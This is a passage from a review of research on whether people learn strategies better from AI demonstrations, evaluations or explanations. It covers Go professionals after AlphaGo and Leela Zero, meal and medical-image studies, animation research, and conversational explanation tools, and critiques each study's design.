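The second generation scored about 405 points more on average than its counterpart in the human-only groups. The last generation, whose members had never watched a machine play, still led by about 229 points, so much of the strategy had survived, though some was lost.

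Players also described their approach in writing. In the groups that began with machines, about 30 to 50 per cent of each later generation wrote that they accepted losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the human-only groups wrote this, except for half of the last generation in the one group where a player had found the strategy. The researchers didn't show these descriptions to other players, so people who could state the rule had worked it out from the moves.

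This is good evidence that people can do more than copy a demonstration even before someone tells them the reason for it. Every network was new to the player, so repeating a remembered route would not have worked. But the learners also worked out their own solution to each problem, which makes them constructive learners in Chi's terms, and then compared it with the demonstration. They might have learned less from just watching a silent video.

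It's less clear how well the players understood the strategy. Before the experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues discarded the roughly 9 per cent of networks in which always taking the biggest immediate reward earned more than taking a loss at every opportunity. In the remaining networks, a player could therefore do fairly well by choosing −50 whenever it appeared, without knowing where the losses led. Including a few networks in which the losses didn't lead to larger rewards would have distinguished players who understood the strategy from those who had only learned to choose −50.

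The human-only groups also watched demonstrations, so the experiment compares good demonstrations with poorer ones, not demonstrations with explanations. The researchers also chose a strategy of suitable difficulty. In their pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without a machine's help, and couldn't learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves.

### Go players before and after they could question the machine

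Professional Go offers a much larger test. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Players could study the moves in AlphaGo's games, but they had to guess the reasons for them. In October 2017, programmers released Leela Zero, which anyone could run. For any position, it displayed candidate moves, an estimated chance of winning after each one, and the predicted sequence of moves that would follow.

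Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the 19 months between these events to compare seeing a machine's moves with seeing its evaluations and continuations. They collected about 1.3 million moves from official matches between Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. They then had Leela Zero choose a move in each position and calculated:

**gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move**

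A player who chooses the program's move has a gap of zero. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points, and it hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory but fell clearly after the release of Leela Zero. Nearly all the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves, and the researchers found none between moves 51 and 140.

Players doing military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and conscripted players had little chance to use the new programs. Their play didn't improve over the same period, so a general rise in the standard of Korean Go can't easily explain the other players' progress. But conscripts also had less practice of every kind, since they played at most one official match a month and missed most of the discussion among professionals.

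Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from a machine's reasoning processes, not from its actions alone. That may be right, but the two programs also differed in other ways. Players had only a fixed set of AlphaGo's games to study. With Leela Zero, they could enter a position from a match they had just lost, try the move they wished they had played and see how the estimate changed. This gave them far more examples, chosen to suit them, and immediate feedback. Some of the later improvement may also have come from ideas in AlphaGo's games that took more than 19 months to absorb.

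Leela Zero showed players its estimated chance of winning with each move and the continuation it expected, but it didn't explain them in words. If it gave one move 62 per cent and another 55 per cent, a player could see which was better but still had to work out why. The Go evidence therefore supports giving learners more than the moves alone, but it doesn't show that they need verbal explanations.

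### Better moves without general principles

Memorisation would improve players' openings but not their middle games. Openings resemble one another from match to match, especially in the corners, so players can prepare them at home with a program. By the middle game, the position is almost always new, and only a general principle would help. But players can't have memorised all of their first 50 moves, because their opponents have also made about 50 by then and matches diverge long before that.

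The gap measures only how close a move comes to the program's choice, so it can't separate memory from understanding. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) showed that it also falls when a player cheats. A 13-year-old professional who secretly used an AI program in an online match had an average gap of 1.0 points over the first 50 moves, compared with 2.4 in her other matches. Using Leela Zero as the judge may also overstate the skill of players who trained with it, because they could pick up its quirks as well as its strengths. Winners in the study did have smaller gaps than losers, which suggests that the measure also reflects skill.

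Other analyses also found that play changed. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), Choi, Kang and colleagues examined 749,190 professional moves. They too found that players improved most early in the game, and that their choices moved closer to the program's. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. Its results suggest that professionals improved partly because they began to try moves nobody had played before. Scientific American reported that the quality of their decisions had previously stayed roughly level for 66 years, so the rise after AlphaGo is unlikely to be a coincidence.

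TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player and blogger, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data in the 2023 paper show only a minimal effect on human performance. A small improvement in the opening might have little effect on the result of a match if the players then make their usual mistakes in the middle game.

Professional Go players describe an experience that fits this pattern in interviews for Michelle Kim's *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* (MIT Technology Review, 2026). One top player said that learning from AI meant developing "a gut feeling" more than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, said that the best players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. According to the article, players now train to reproduce AI's moves as closely as they can, even when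 they don't understand them. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, plays the same move as the program more than 37 per cent of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*.

Intuition can still count as understanding if it leads a player to better moves in positions she has never seen, because she can use it on her own. Lee Sedol writes in Google's *8 years later* that he believes students can learn far more by studying games played by AI. But a player who can't state a principle will struggle to check it, correct it or teach it except by showing more games.

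### Strategies for planning

Some machine-generated strategies consist of mental steps, which are hard to demonstrate. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, taught people a computer-discovered strategy for planning when early rewards are a poor guide to later ones. The strategy is to look first at the possible final outcomes and work back from the best. The researchers made planning visible by hiding each reward until people clicked on it, so a tutor could give feedback on which rewards they inspected as well as on the route they took. People trained by the tutor did better than people who practised in more conventional ways, and the benefit lasted and carried over to a harder task.

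This problem closely resembles the one in Brinkmann and colleagues' networks, and people again learned to look past immediate rewards. Here they learned from feedback on each step of their thinking, whereas the other experiment showed them a replay of good moves. Someone who saw only the finished routes would have had to guess what the planner looked at first.

Written instructions can also teach such strategies. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker and colleagues (2022) had a computer turn its strategies into written steps. People planned road trips and chose mortgages better with these steps. But the steps were decision aids, so the improvement doesn't show how well people would have done without them.

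### When words are needed

People seem to need verbal explanations least when a demonstration shows why the strategy works. In the points game, a single replay shows both three losses and a run of 400-point rewards, so the connection between them is hard to miss. Similarly, a student who closely watches the four-turn sequence for the Rubik's Cube can see the last turn restore what the second disrupted.

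The circuit strategy is different because watching an expert doesn't show why they chose a test. A learner who watches an expert test the cable after the fourth of eight gates sees a bulb light up or stay dark, as it might after any other test. The expert chose that cable by comparing it with tests they didn't make, which a replay doesn't show. The counters game has the same difficulty, because watching someone take two counters from ten draws attention to the two taken and not to the eight left. Enough examples might reveal either rule, but a sentence stating the rule would be quicker if the learner could understand it. It would also help where a wrong rule produces the right moves, as "always take the loss" does in the points game.

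Nobody can yet explain with confidence the reasons behind AlphaZero's chess ideas or much of modern Go. Schut and colleagues describe their concepts but warn that the descriptions may not capture them fully. A language model could write fluently about the same positions, but it might describe a familiar human idea that happens to fit. When the machine's reason is unknown, its moves and continuations are safer teaching material than an explanation, especially for experts who can work out much of the purpose themselves.

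None of these studies gave two groups the same demonstrations and explained the reason behind them to only one group. The points game would be a good place to start, because players have already written down the rule in their own words. Researchers could give half of the groups those descriptions along with the replays, then see whether the strategy persists in more than nine groups out of 15.

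## Giving the answer, the reason or both

Adding a stated rule to the replays would show how much a reason helps someone who already has the answer. Researchers have made that comparison on simpler tasks, such as reading breast scans and recognising cities from photographs. Others have given only the reason. An ideal experiment would have four groups, given the answer, the reason, both or neither, and would then test everyone alone. Nobody seems to have run it, so the evidence comes from several partial comparisons.

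### Reasons without answers

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran three experiments in which people saw two meals and picked the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each participant answered three questions on each of eight facts. The first measured what the person already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third was a test without help.

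Each participant got three kinds of help, on different facts. For some facts, they found out only whether their choice was right. For others, they also saw a one-sentence reason after choosing. For the rest, a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant advised them, and they didn't find out whether their choice was right. The Meal Assistant never made a mistake, although the instructions warned people that it might. Its advice was what changed between experiments. The figures show how much of the possible improvement people made between the first question and the final test:

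| What the Meal Assistant gave | People | Right or wrong only | Right or wrong, then the reason | Meal Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and reason | 251 | 0.189 | 0.325 | 0.206 |
| Recommendation and reason, after the person's own first choice | 268 | 0.157 | 0.354 | 0.121 |
| Reason alone | 221 | 0.138 | 0.320 | 0.342 |

In the third experiment, the reason alone produced far more learning than minimal feedback (0.342 against 0.138, p = 0.0007). In the first, a recommendation with a reason produced hardly any more (0.206 against 0.189), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants and reached the same conclusions. (The paper gives the size of this second sample as both 270 and 300.)

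People who had to choose for themselves didn't make worse choices on the questions with help, either. People made 42 per cent of the possible improvement with the reason alone, compared with 34 per cent when they also had a recommendation.

However, these two kinds of help never appeared in the same experiment. Recruitment probably doesn't explain the difference. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid workers, but the repeat of the third used only volunteers. Green arrows on the screen also pointed to the answer in the first experiment and to the reason in the third. Gajos and Mamykina doubt that this mattered much, because people learned well from reasons shown without arrows after they had chosen.

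### Why drawing the conclusion might matter

Someone who reads "choose the meal on the left, because avocados contain a lot of fat" can click on the left and move on, but someone who reads only the reason has to find the avocado, check that the other meal has nothing as fatty, and then choose. In Chi's terms, she is a constructive learner because she produces an answer she wasn't given. Gajos and Mamykina had a precedent in navigation research, where people using a map that showed their location found their way equally well with or without turn directions, but learned more about their surroundings without them.

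An answer does not always stop people from learning from a reason. People who chose a meal first and then saw the reason ended up with both, since being told "not quite" revealed the answer when there were only two meals. They learned about as much as people who had the reason alone. In the second experiment, the Meal Assistant provided nearly the same information in the same order, yet people learned no more than from minimal feedback.

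Gajos and Mamykina offer several possible explanations. People may pay more attention to feedback on their answer than to optional advice, or take a human expert's explanation more seriously than an AI's. Participants may also have treated the advice as a recommendation to accept or reject, without thinking about the reason. A study could separate these possibilities by showing everyone the same sentence after their choice, but varying whether it was described as feedback or advice and whether it came from a person or an AI.

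Giving only the reason and leaving learners to draw the conclusion also helped some people more than others. Those who said they enjoyed hard thinking made 39 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 26 per cent for the rest.

The final test also required much less than using a strategy does. A person could pass by remembering that avocados are fatty and noticing one on a plate. The result is good evidence that people learn a fact better when they have to use it, but learning to play a game or find a fault requires more than knowing facts.

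### Adding a reason to the answer

Other studies gave everyone the answer and only some people the reason. In *Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems*, Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues (2024) taught 249 novices to recognise cancer in breast scans. In each of ten rounds, people studied one scan with cancer and one without, both correctly labelled, and then classified four new scans alone. For 127 people, highlights on the labelled scans marked the areas that had most influenced an AI's classification. The other 122 saw only the labels.

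In the last round, people who had seen highlights got 84.7 per cent right, compared with 82.4 per cent for the others. Based on the published averages, the gap over all ten rounds was about 2.5 points (p = 0.077). Spitzer and colleagues say this confirms their hypothesis, but the result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The benefit was also small even though the conditions were favourable. The researchers used only fairly clear scans that the AI had classified correctly, with highlights that matched doctors' own markings.

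Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, found even less benefit from explanations. They asked 573 people to decide whether street photographs came from Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each of their ten answers, participants saw the AI's answer. For 281 of them, the program also highlighted the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI, such as the red brick typical of Hamburg. The average score was 5.3 out of ten. The published correlation implies that the highlights added about a quarter of a point, which could easily be due to chance.

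People guessed the city in each photograph before seeing any help with it, but they took no separate final test. Their scores included the first photograph, which they saw before the AI had taught them anything, so a real benefit would have been harder to detect. The feedback came from the AI, which was right about 88 per cent of the time, and people never found out the true city.

Förster and colleagues measured "learning outcome" by asking people to rate how much they had learned. Among the 233 people who had visited neither Germany nor Israel, those who saw highlights found the feedback more informative, and people who found it more informative said they had learned more. But across the whole sample, these ratings had almost no correlation with scores (0.06), so they show that people liked the highlights but not that the highlights helped them learn.

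*Benefits of Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), a study from Eindhoven University of Technology, was better designed to measure what people could do alone. Its 458 participants tried to predict the next symbol in a sequence over 80 turns. Some had no AI, some had AI advice, and some had AI advice with explanations. The study removed the AI after 40 turns. People with explanations learned faster than both other groups and coped better with losing the AI, although the benefit was much smaller on harder tasks.

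This is more encouraging evidence for explanations, because people did the second half without help and one comparison group had the same AI without the reasons. But the sequence was fixed, apart from some random noise, so people could have done well in the second half by remembering it. A new sequence with the same kind of pattern would have better tested whether they could apply what they had learned.

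The evidence for adding reasons to answers is therefore weak for pictures and somewhat better for sequences. Highlights may be a poor test of reasons in general, because they show where to look without explaining what to look for. A novice who sees a highlighted patch on a scan still has to work out how it differs from healthy tissue. Words could explain the difference, but in Asher and colleagues' maths study, adding written explanations to the correct equation helped little.

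### Reasons aimed at a likely mistake

An explanation can also be accurate and clear but miss what the learner got wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations based on predictions of people's mistakes. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes exercising indoors in a group. The AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in its favour, including its gentle intensity and group classes. In the new kind, the AI says that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates is better for flexibility.

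The system uses two scoring models, one based on an expert's choices and the other on those of ordinary people. Both rate how well an exercise suits a character's fitness, goals and preferences, but they give these features different weights. The expert model picks the answer, and the other model picks the wrong answer that people are most likely to give. For each feature, the system then calculates:

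**difference = expert weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely mistake)**

A positive difference favors the AI's choice, and a negative one favors the mistaken choice. The explanation leaves out features on which the two choices don't differ. The language model GPT-4 then turns the result into sentences.

Participants answered five questions alone, practised on 14 and answered another five alone. After adjusting for scores on the first five, the final results were:

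| Help during practice | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI's answer with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| AI's answer compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| AI's answer compared with the person's own, after they had answered | 43% |
| AI's answer compared with the likely mistake | 47% |

The comparison between 47 and 39 per cent (p = 0.02) is the most useful because both groups saw the AI's answers and only the reasons differed. The content of an explanation can therefore affect what people later do alone. Predicting the mistake may account for only part of the gain, since the advantage over a random alternative was less certain (p = 0.09). Shorter text or having two options to compare may also have helped.

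The comparison with people who had no help is less informative. People with AI help saw both its answers and its reasons, and no group saw only the answers, so the study can't show how much the reasons added. The researchers also excluded people with AI help who scored close to chance, but they don't mention doing the same for people without it, which could make the AI look more helpful than it was.

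People in this study learned even though they saw the answer and the reason together, which seems to conflict with Gajos and Mamykina's first experiment. One difference is that Gajos and Mamykina gave help with each fact once, whereas the same seven exercises and considerations came up in all 14 practice questions in this study. Someone who ignored the point about flexibility the first time had more chances to notice it.

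People who had to answer first scored 43 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for people who saw the likely mistake straight away, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that learners have to struggle alone before an explanation can help. However, everyone learned and took the final test in the same session, so the study can't show which group would have remembered more a month later.

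Explanations aimed at people's likely mistakes didn't help them spot the AI's errors any better than ordinary explanations did. The AI was wrong on four of the 14 practice questions, and people followed its bad advice 58 per cent of the time with either kind. They could evidently learn the general considerations and still accept a bad answer from the AI.

### Learning by damaging a power plant

Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024), in *Let people fail!*, used a task in which each action changes the situation, unlike choosing an exercise, which is a single decision that doesn't affect the next question. People had 30 minutes to learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant, without knowing the goal in advance. They could choose among 12 actions, such as adding water or moving the control rods.

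A computer had learned a strategy for the plant by trial and error. The strategy was a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no conditions. Twenty-two people could ask a talking computer what it would do and why, another 22 could ask a humanoid robot, and 11 had no assistant. The reason was one condition from the tree, so the advice might be to add water because the level in the steam generator was low.

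The 11 people who practised without an expert took more actions during practice and damaged the plant more often. Afterwards, they did better on a written test than three of the four assisted groups, with p-values from 0.013 to 0.036. Their advantage was clearest on questions about what would happen after a particular action. Matarese and colleagues suggest that people without an expert beside them felt freer to explore.

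It's less clear that the self-taught group had learned a better strategy. Between the learning and testing phases, everyone spent ten minutes running the plant without help, and the researchers found no differences in behaviour between this group and the others. Breaking the plant may teach someone how it reacts without teaching them how to get the most energy from it. With only 11 people in the group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a difference in how well they ran the plant.

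The groups differed in other ways as well. Assisted people spent some of their 30 minutes listening to answers, so they had less time to practise. Those with the talking computer took part in Germany, and the self-taught group in Italy. Because assisted people could ask for both actions and reasons, the study can't show which held them back, if either did.

The experiment didn't test whether people should fail first and get an explanation afterwards, although the paper's title might suggest that they should. The people who explored alone never received an explanation from the assistant. To test that order, researchers could let everyone run the plant alone for 15 minutes, then give half of them the reasons for the machine's actions while the other half keeps exploring.

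The experiment included a version of Buçinca and colleagues' idea. For half of the assisted people, the program chose a condition that separated its own action from the one the person was about to take. These people knew no more at the end than those who got conditions chosen for their general importance. With about 11 people in each group, this is weak evidence against aiming explanations at people's mistakes. But the method might plausibly work less well here, because the effect of moving a control rod depends on what the operator does next, whereas the difference between pilates and resistance training is apparent once someone points it out.

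### Revealing a move or flagging a moment

Chess has the same property, and Poulidis, Ge and colleagues used the game to compare two kinds of help, neither of which includes a reason. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 players with master titles, played full games. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as important but left the player to find the move. In the rest, it gave no help.

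Revealing the move led to the best immediate choice, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Flagging the moment improved the immediate choice by less, but players also made better moves afterwards. Overall, players did better with either kind of help than with none. Stronger players got over 70 per cent as much benefit from a flag as from the move itself, while weaker players benefited less from flags and often needed more explicit help.

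This experiment measures how well people play with help, not how much they learn. Players made the later moves unaided, but in the same game and in positions that the AI's advice had helped to create. A player who does badly after being shown a move may have lost track of that game without becoming worse at chess, and one who thinks hard after a flag may play no better the next day. To measure learning, the researchers would have had to give everyone new positions after the AI was gone. Two of them, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, came closer to this in their 12-week chess course.

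The results still suggest a problem for tutors. A flag leaves the player to do the thinking that leads to a move, and that thinking is also useful for the next one. A revealed move comes without the plan behind it. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a machine's best move assumes equally good moves afterwards, which a person may not find. They start from a standard way of valuing an action:

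**value of an action = immediate reward + value of the situation it leads to**

The best move to recommend depends on the player's skill and goal. Suppose a strong chess program would win 90 per cent of games after a complicated sacrifice and 75 per cent after a quiet move, while a club player might win 40 per cent after the sacrifice and 60 per cent after the quiet move. The quiet move is better advice for a club player who only wants to win this game. A club player who wants to learn the program's strategy needs the sacrifice, along with enough of the plan to make it work.

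### How far single decisions are a guide

For a single decision, a tutor can often leave out the answer because the reason nearly reveals it. The sentence about avocados, for example, leaves a choice between two meals. But for the four-turn Rubik's Cube sequence, a reason without the moves would be close to useless to most beginners. A student could read that the sequence moves the white-orange piece into the cross and then repairs the damage it caused, and still not know which turns to make. There are 12 possible quarter turns at each step, so the student would have 12⁴, or 20,736, sequences to consider.

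When a strategy has many steps, the answer also helps teach it. In Brinkmann and colleagues' points game, for example, players worked out the rule from the moves. Gajos and Mamykina mention a chess project in which people learned from recommended moves with carefully written reasons. They suspect that chess players think hard about a position anyway, so seeing the answer may harm their learning less than it would for someone clicking through a food quiz.

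The results from single decisions apply more directly when each step can stand alone, as when choosing the first test in a faulty circuit. A tutor could give the rule about splitting the suspected components evenly without naming the test, and the learner would have only a few tests to compare.

For longer sequences, a tutor can leave out part of the answer. It could show the student D′, F′ and R, point out that the front piece of the cross is now out of place, and ask for the last turn. The student would choose from 12 turns instead of 20,736 sequences, and would have to use the reason to find the right one. This is worth trying because Roelle and colleagues got better results from explanations with gaps, although neither they nor Gajos and Mamykina tested it on a machine-generated strategy with many steps.

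## Animation, text and chat: effects on understanding and trust

A tutor that withholds the last turn of a Rubik's Cube sequence can animate the first three, print them as a row of pictures, describe them in words, or wait for the student to ask. Each format requires the student to imagine, remember or ask about different things, so the same explanation might work well in one and badly in another. ALLURE offers animation and chat together, and its pilot couldn't separate their effects. Most experiments that compare formats have used science lessons or explanations of single AI decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

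### What movement shows and what it hides

Someone who sees a cube only before and after a turn has to work out which face moved and which way. An animation shows the movement. *Does animation enhance learning?* (Berney and Bétrancourt, 2016) describes two ways this could help. It can spare learners the effort of imagining a change, and it can make the change understandable to beginners who couldn't have imagined it at all. Both benefits should matter most when learners need to learn the movement itself.

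The drawback of animation is that each image disappears when the next one appears. To see why the sequence D′, F′, R, F ends as it does, a student has to notice that F′ moves the front piece of the cross out of place, remember this during R, and recognise that F puts the piece back. Five still pictures, showing the cube at the start and after each turn, would let her look back and forth. The front piece would be out of place in the third and fourth pictures and back in place in the fifth. However, the stills would show less clearly which way each face turns.

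Berney and Bétrancourt also mention an "illusion of understanding", in which learners who follow an animation easily may not try hard to work out why things move as they do.

### How much animation helps

*Instructional animation versus static pictures* (Höffler and Leutner, 2007) combined 76 comparisons from 26 studies. On average, people who learned from animations scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than those who learned from still pictures. If scores follow a bell curve, the average animation learner would beat about 64 per cent of the picture group. Berney and Bétrancourt later combined 140 comparisons covering 7,036 people and found a smaller average difference of 0.23, which corresponds to 59 per cent. Animation did significantly better in 31 per cent of their comparisons and still pictures did better in 10 per cent. The rest showed no clear difference.

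The two teams sorted the lessons in slightly different ways. The table gives animation's advantage in standard deviations, with the number of comparisons in brackets:

| What people had to learn | Höffler and Leutner | Berney and Bétrancourt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.44 (40) | 0.34 (32) |
| Concepts | – | 0.16 (93) |
| Solving problems | 0.24 (31) | – |
| Procedures | 1.06 (5) | 0.39 (15) |

The figure of 1.06, which looks very promising for a cube tutor, rests on only five comparisons. Three came from a 1973 study in which recruits learned to take apart a machine gun, and two from a study of bandaging a hand. All five used video, which Berney and Bétrancourt left out of their analysis. Their own estimate for procedures could mean anything from a slightly harmful effect to a very helpful one (−0.15 to 0.92).

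Turning a cube is a physical procedure, but a student first has to decide which turns to make. To use the white cross rule, she has to check where the misplaced piece is and which way its white sticker faces. If an animation always starts from a suitable position, she never has to make that check, so she could learn the four turns perfectly and still not know when to use them.

One of the studies in Höffler and Leutner's collection taught 84 undergraduates how chess pieces move. All four of its comparisons favoured animation, two of them by so much that Höffler and Leutner treated them as outliers and scaled them down. However, the reason for making a move is harder to show on a screen than the move itself.

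The kind of picture seems to matter too. Berney and Bétrancourt found an advantage of 0.25 for animations that looked like the things they depicted, but only 0.01 for abstract ones, in which position or movement stands for something like time or quantity. Höffler and Leutner found no benefit from decorative animations. Animation therefore looks more promising for the cube, which can be shown as it is, than for the circuit strategy, where a tutor would need to show groups of suspects growing and shrinking on a diagram. However, these figures come from comparing different studies, which varied in much more than their pictures.

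### Pause and rewind

The evidence is mixed on whether letting learners stop and replay an animation helps them, as it should if the trouble is that images vanish. Berney and Bétrancourt cite several experiments in which control over the pace improved learning, including one on tying nautical knots, but many others in which it made no difference, even for beginners.

In their own analysis, animation beat still pictures by 0.31 standard deviations when it ran at a fixed pace. The advantage shrank as learners gained more control, and with full control, still pictures did slightly better (by 0.12, which could easily be due to chance). These results don't show that a pause button does harm, because only 12 comparisons involved full control and each figure measures only the gap between animation and still pictures. The gap could have narrowed because learners did better with the pictures, for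 instance if they could step through those at their own pace too.

Beginners may also not know when to pause the animation. In the cube sequence, the best moment is just after F′, but only a student who already suspects that something has gone wrong would pause there. A tutor could stop the animation at that point and ask her which piece of the cross has moved.

### Words beside pictures

A student who reads a chat message while the cube is turning misses the turns. If the message is spoken, she can listen and watch at the same time. Berney and Bétrancourt found that animation's advantage over still pictures had an effect size of about 0.3 with spoken commentary and 0.1 with written text.

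They also describe experiments that come closer to varying the format alone, in which some people heard the commentary and others read it. In most, people learned more by listening. But when learners controlled the pace, the benefit disappeared in one study and reversed in another, perhaps because they could stop the picture to read. If ALLURE's students always pause before they read, adding a voice might not help them much.

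Animations had their biggest advantage over pictures, about 0.9, in 14 comparisons where neither included words. This may be because pictures are hard to follow without commentary, so the result doesn't show that tutors should leave out words.

A narrated lesson can also guide where people look. In *Look Over There! Dynamic Visual Guidance for AI-Narrated Slides* (2026), 24 people watched AI-narrated slides in two versions, one with moving visual guidance and one static. After five and a half minutes, they scored 6.5 points on the moving version and 5.5 on the static one (p = 0.035). The next day, the scores were 5.1 and 4.5 out of eight (p = 0.054), so the benefit was smaller and less certain. A tutor could use the same technique to draw attention to the front piece of the cross while explaining what F′ does to it.

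*The influence of visual cognitive style when learning from instructional animations* reports no overall difference between animations and still pictures, but people with a strongly visual style of thinking understood more from the still pictures. The researchers think these people benefit from having to animate the pictures in their heads. Chi's ranking would predict this, since animating the pictures is a constructive activity.

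### The formats people prefer

The format learners prefer may not be the one that teaches them best. In *Developing an explainable artificial intelligence tool for training novices*, a thesis from Queensland, Barigye trained 219 people to classify images of skin conditions, randomly assigning them to five groups. Four groups each received a different kind of explanation: typical cases, similar examples, highlights on the image, or text from ChatGPT. The fifth group received no explanations.

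The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or speed, but people clearly preferred text, alone or with pictures, to highlights alone. Their confidence rose during the experiment although they remained poor at the task, and it stayed up even after they saw how badly they were doing.

With about 44 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The formats also carried different information. A similar example shows what another case looks like, while a highlight shows which part of the current case affected the AI, so even if one format had clearly worked best, the study couldn't have shown that the format was the reason. We also can't attribute the extra confidence to the explanations, because people often feel surer after practising anything. But anyone judging the tutor by its students' ratings would have concluded that text was working, when there was no sign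 that it taught them more than highlights did.

### What chat adds

The writer of a fixed explanation has to guess what the reader doesn't know. In a chat, students can ask about what they don't understand, such as why the centres of a cube matter, and skip what they already know.

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), people discussed explanations of AI decisions with a human expert. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these discussions significantly improved people's understanding of the explanations and their trust in them. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the expert with a chatbot. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20, which studied explanations of how AI systems classify images. One group used a chatbot the researchers had trained for the purpose, another used the general model it was based on, and the third read about the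 explanations on its own.

People who used the specially trained chatbot gained more understanding and more trust than either of the other groups. The study compared chat directly with fixed material, but each group had only 20 people. Three annotators judged the trained chatbot's answers to be more accurate than the other chatbot's, so the benefit probably came partly from better answers and not just from being able to ask questions.

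In *Explainable AI as an Interactional Resource*, Chen varied whether a chatbot gave reasons for its answers. Seventy-two students took three half-hour lessons in R, a programming language for statistics. A third had no AI, a third had a chatbot that gave only answers, and a third had one that also gave the reasons in steps. If a student asked why an average came out as "NA", R's mark for a missing value, the answer-only chatbot gave the corrected command. The other chatbot also explained that the data contained a missing value, which R carries through its arithmetic, and how the new command avoids this.

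In Chen's preliminary results, students who got reasons scored 3.4 points higher on a test of concepts than students who got only answers (p = 0.031), after adjusting for their starting scores. The answer-only group did about as well as the students without AI. These results favour explanations more than Asher and colleagues' maths study did, perhaps because students can learn less about why something works from a corrected R command than from a correct equation. In that respect, the command resembles the last turn of the cube sequence. Each group had only 24 students, so the result needs repeating.

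### Questions learners don't think to ask

Chat depends on learners noticing what they don't understand, which they don't always do. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI system that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact about them changed, such as their rate of on-time payments. The researchers asked which three facts had affected the actual score most. The curves don't show this, but all nine people thought they could tell from the curves' size or shape.

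The researchers then let people use a chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation. People got the information they wanted but often kept their mistaken idea. Even after seeing a proper ranking of the facts, one person preferred to read the ranking off the curves.

A chatbot could also help someone learning a machine-generated strategy apply a wrong rule, even if it answers her questions correctly. Suppose she has the same wrong rule as DeepSeek R1, which is to choose a circuit test by counting the gates along one path. If she asks how many gates are on the path, the chatbot's correct answer, "three", helps her apply that rule.

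Xuan and colleagues designed a chatbot to catch such mistakes. When a question goes beyond what the explanation on the screen can support, the chatbot points this out, explains why, and provides an explanation that does answer the question. They tested it with 316 people, who saw either the curves or a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the score. Some saw the explanation with only a brief note about what it showed, others used a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but didn't offer another, and the rest used the full version. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

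The researchers then removed the chatbots and showed everyone explanations for two new applicants. Of the ten questions they asked, the explanation could answer four. The correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The figures are percentages of correct responses, and those for the answerable questions about curves are worked out from the published averages:

| Explanation and type of question | Note only | Chat about limits | Full chat |
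|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, answerable | 68 | 79 | 80 |
| Chart, unanswerable | 29 | 50 | 66 |
| Curves, answerable | 76 | 72 | 89 |
| Curves, unanswerable | 16 | 34 | 61 |

People who used the full chatbot scored higher on the answerable questions, so they hadn't just become more willing to choose "cannot tell", which would have lowered those scores. They didn't rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand than the other participants did, so the improvement wouldn't have shown up in a questionnaire about clarity.

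It is less clear whether people needed a conversation to learn this. Nobody read the same warnings and extra explanations as fixed text, and chat users spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with ten for the people who saw only a note. A paragraph on what the curves can't show might have worked just as well. But its writer would have had to predict which mistakes readers would make, and a paragraph covering every possible mistake would be too long to read. The researchers could test this by giving each person in a separate group the transcript of someone else's chat to read.

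A tutor can also question the student, as the chatbot in Asher and colleagues' maths study did. This helps a student who doesn't know what to ask, if the tutor's questions reveal how she is thinking. "Which gates could still be faulty if the bulb stays off?" would expose the path-counting mistake, but "Do you understand?" probably wouldn't.

### When explanations make people too trusting

A good conversation may also make people accept advice they should reject. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. In each of ten cases, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's judgement and could change their minds. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

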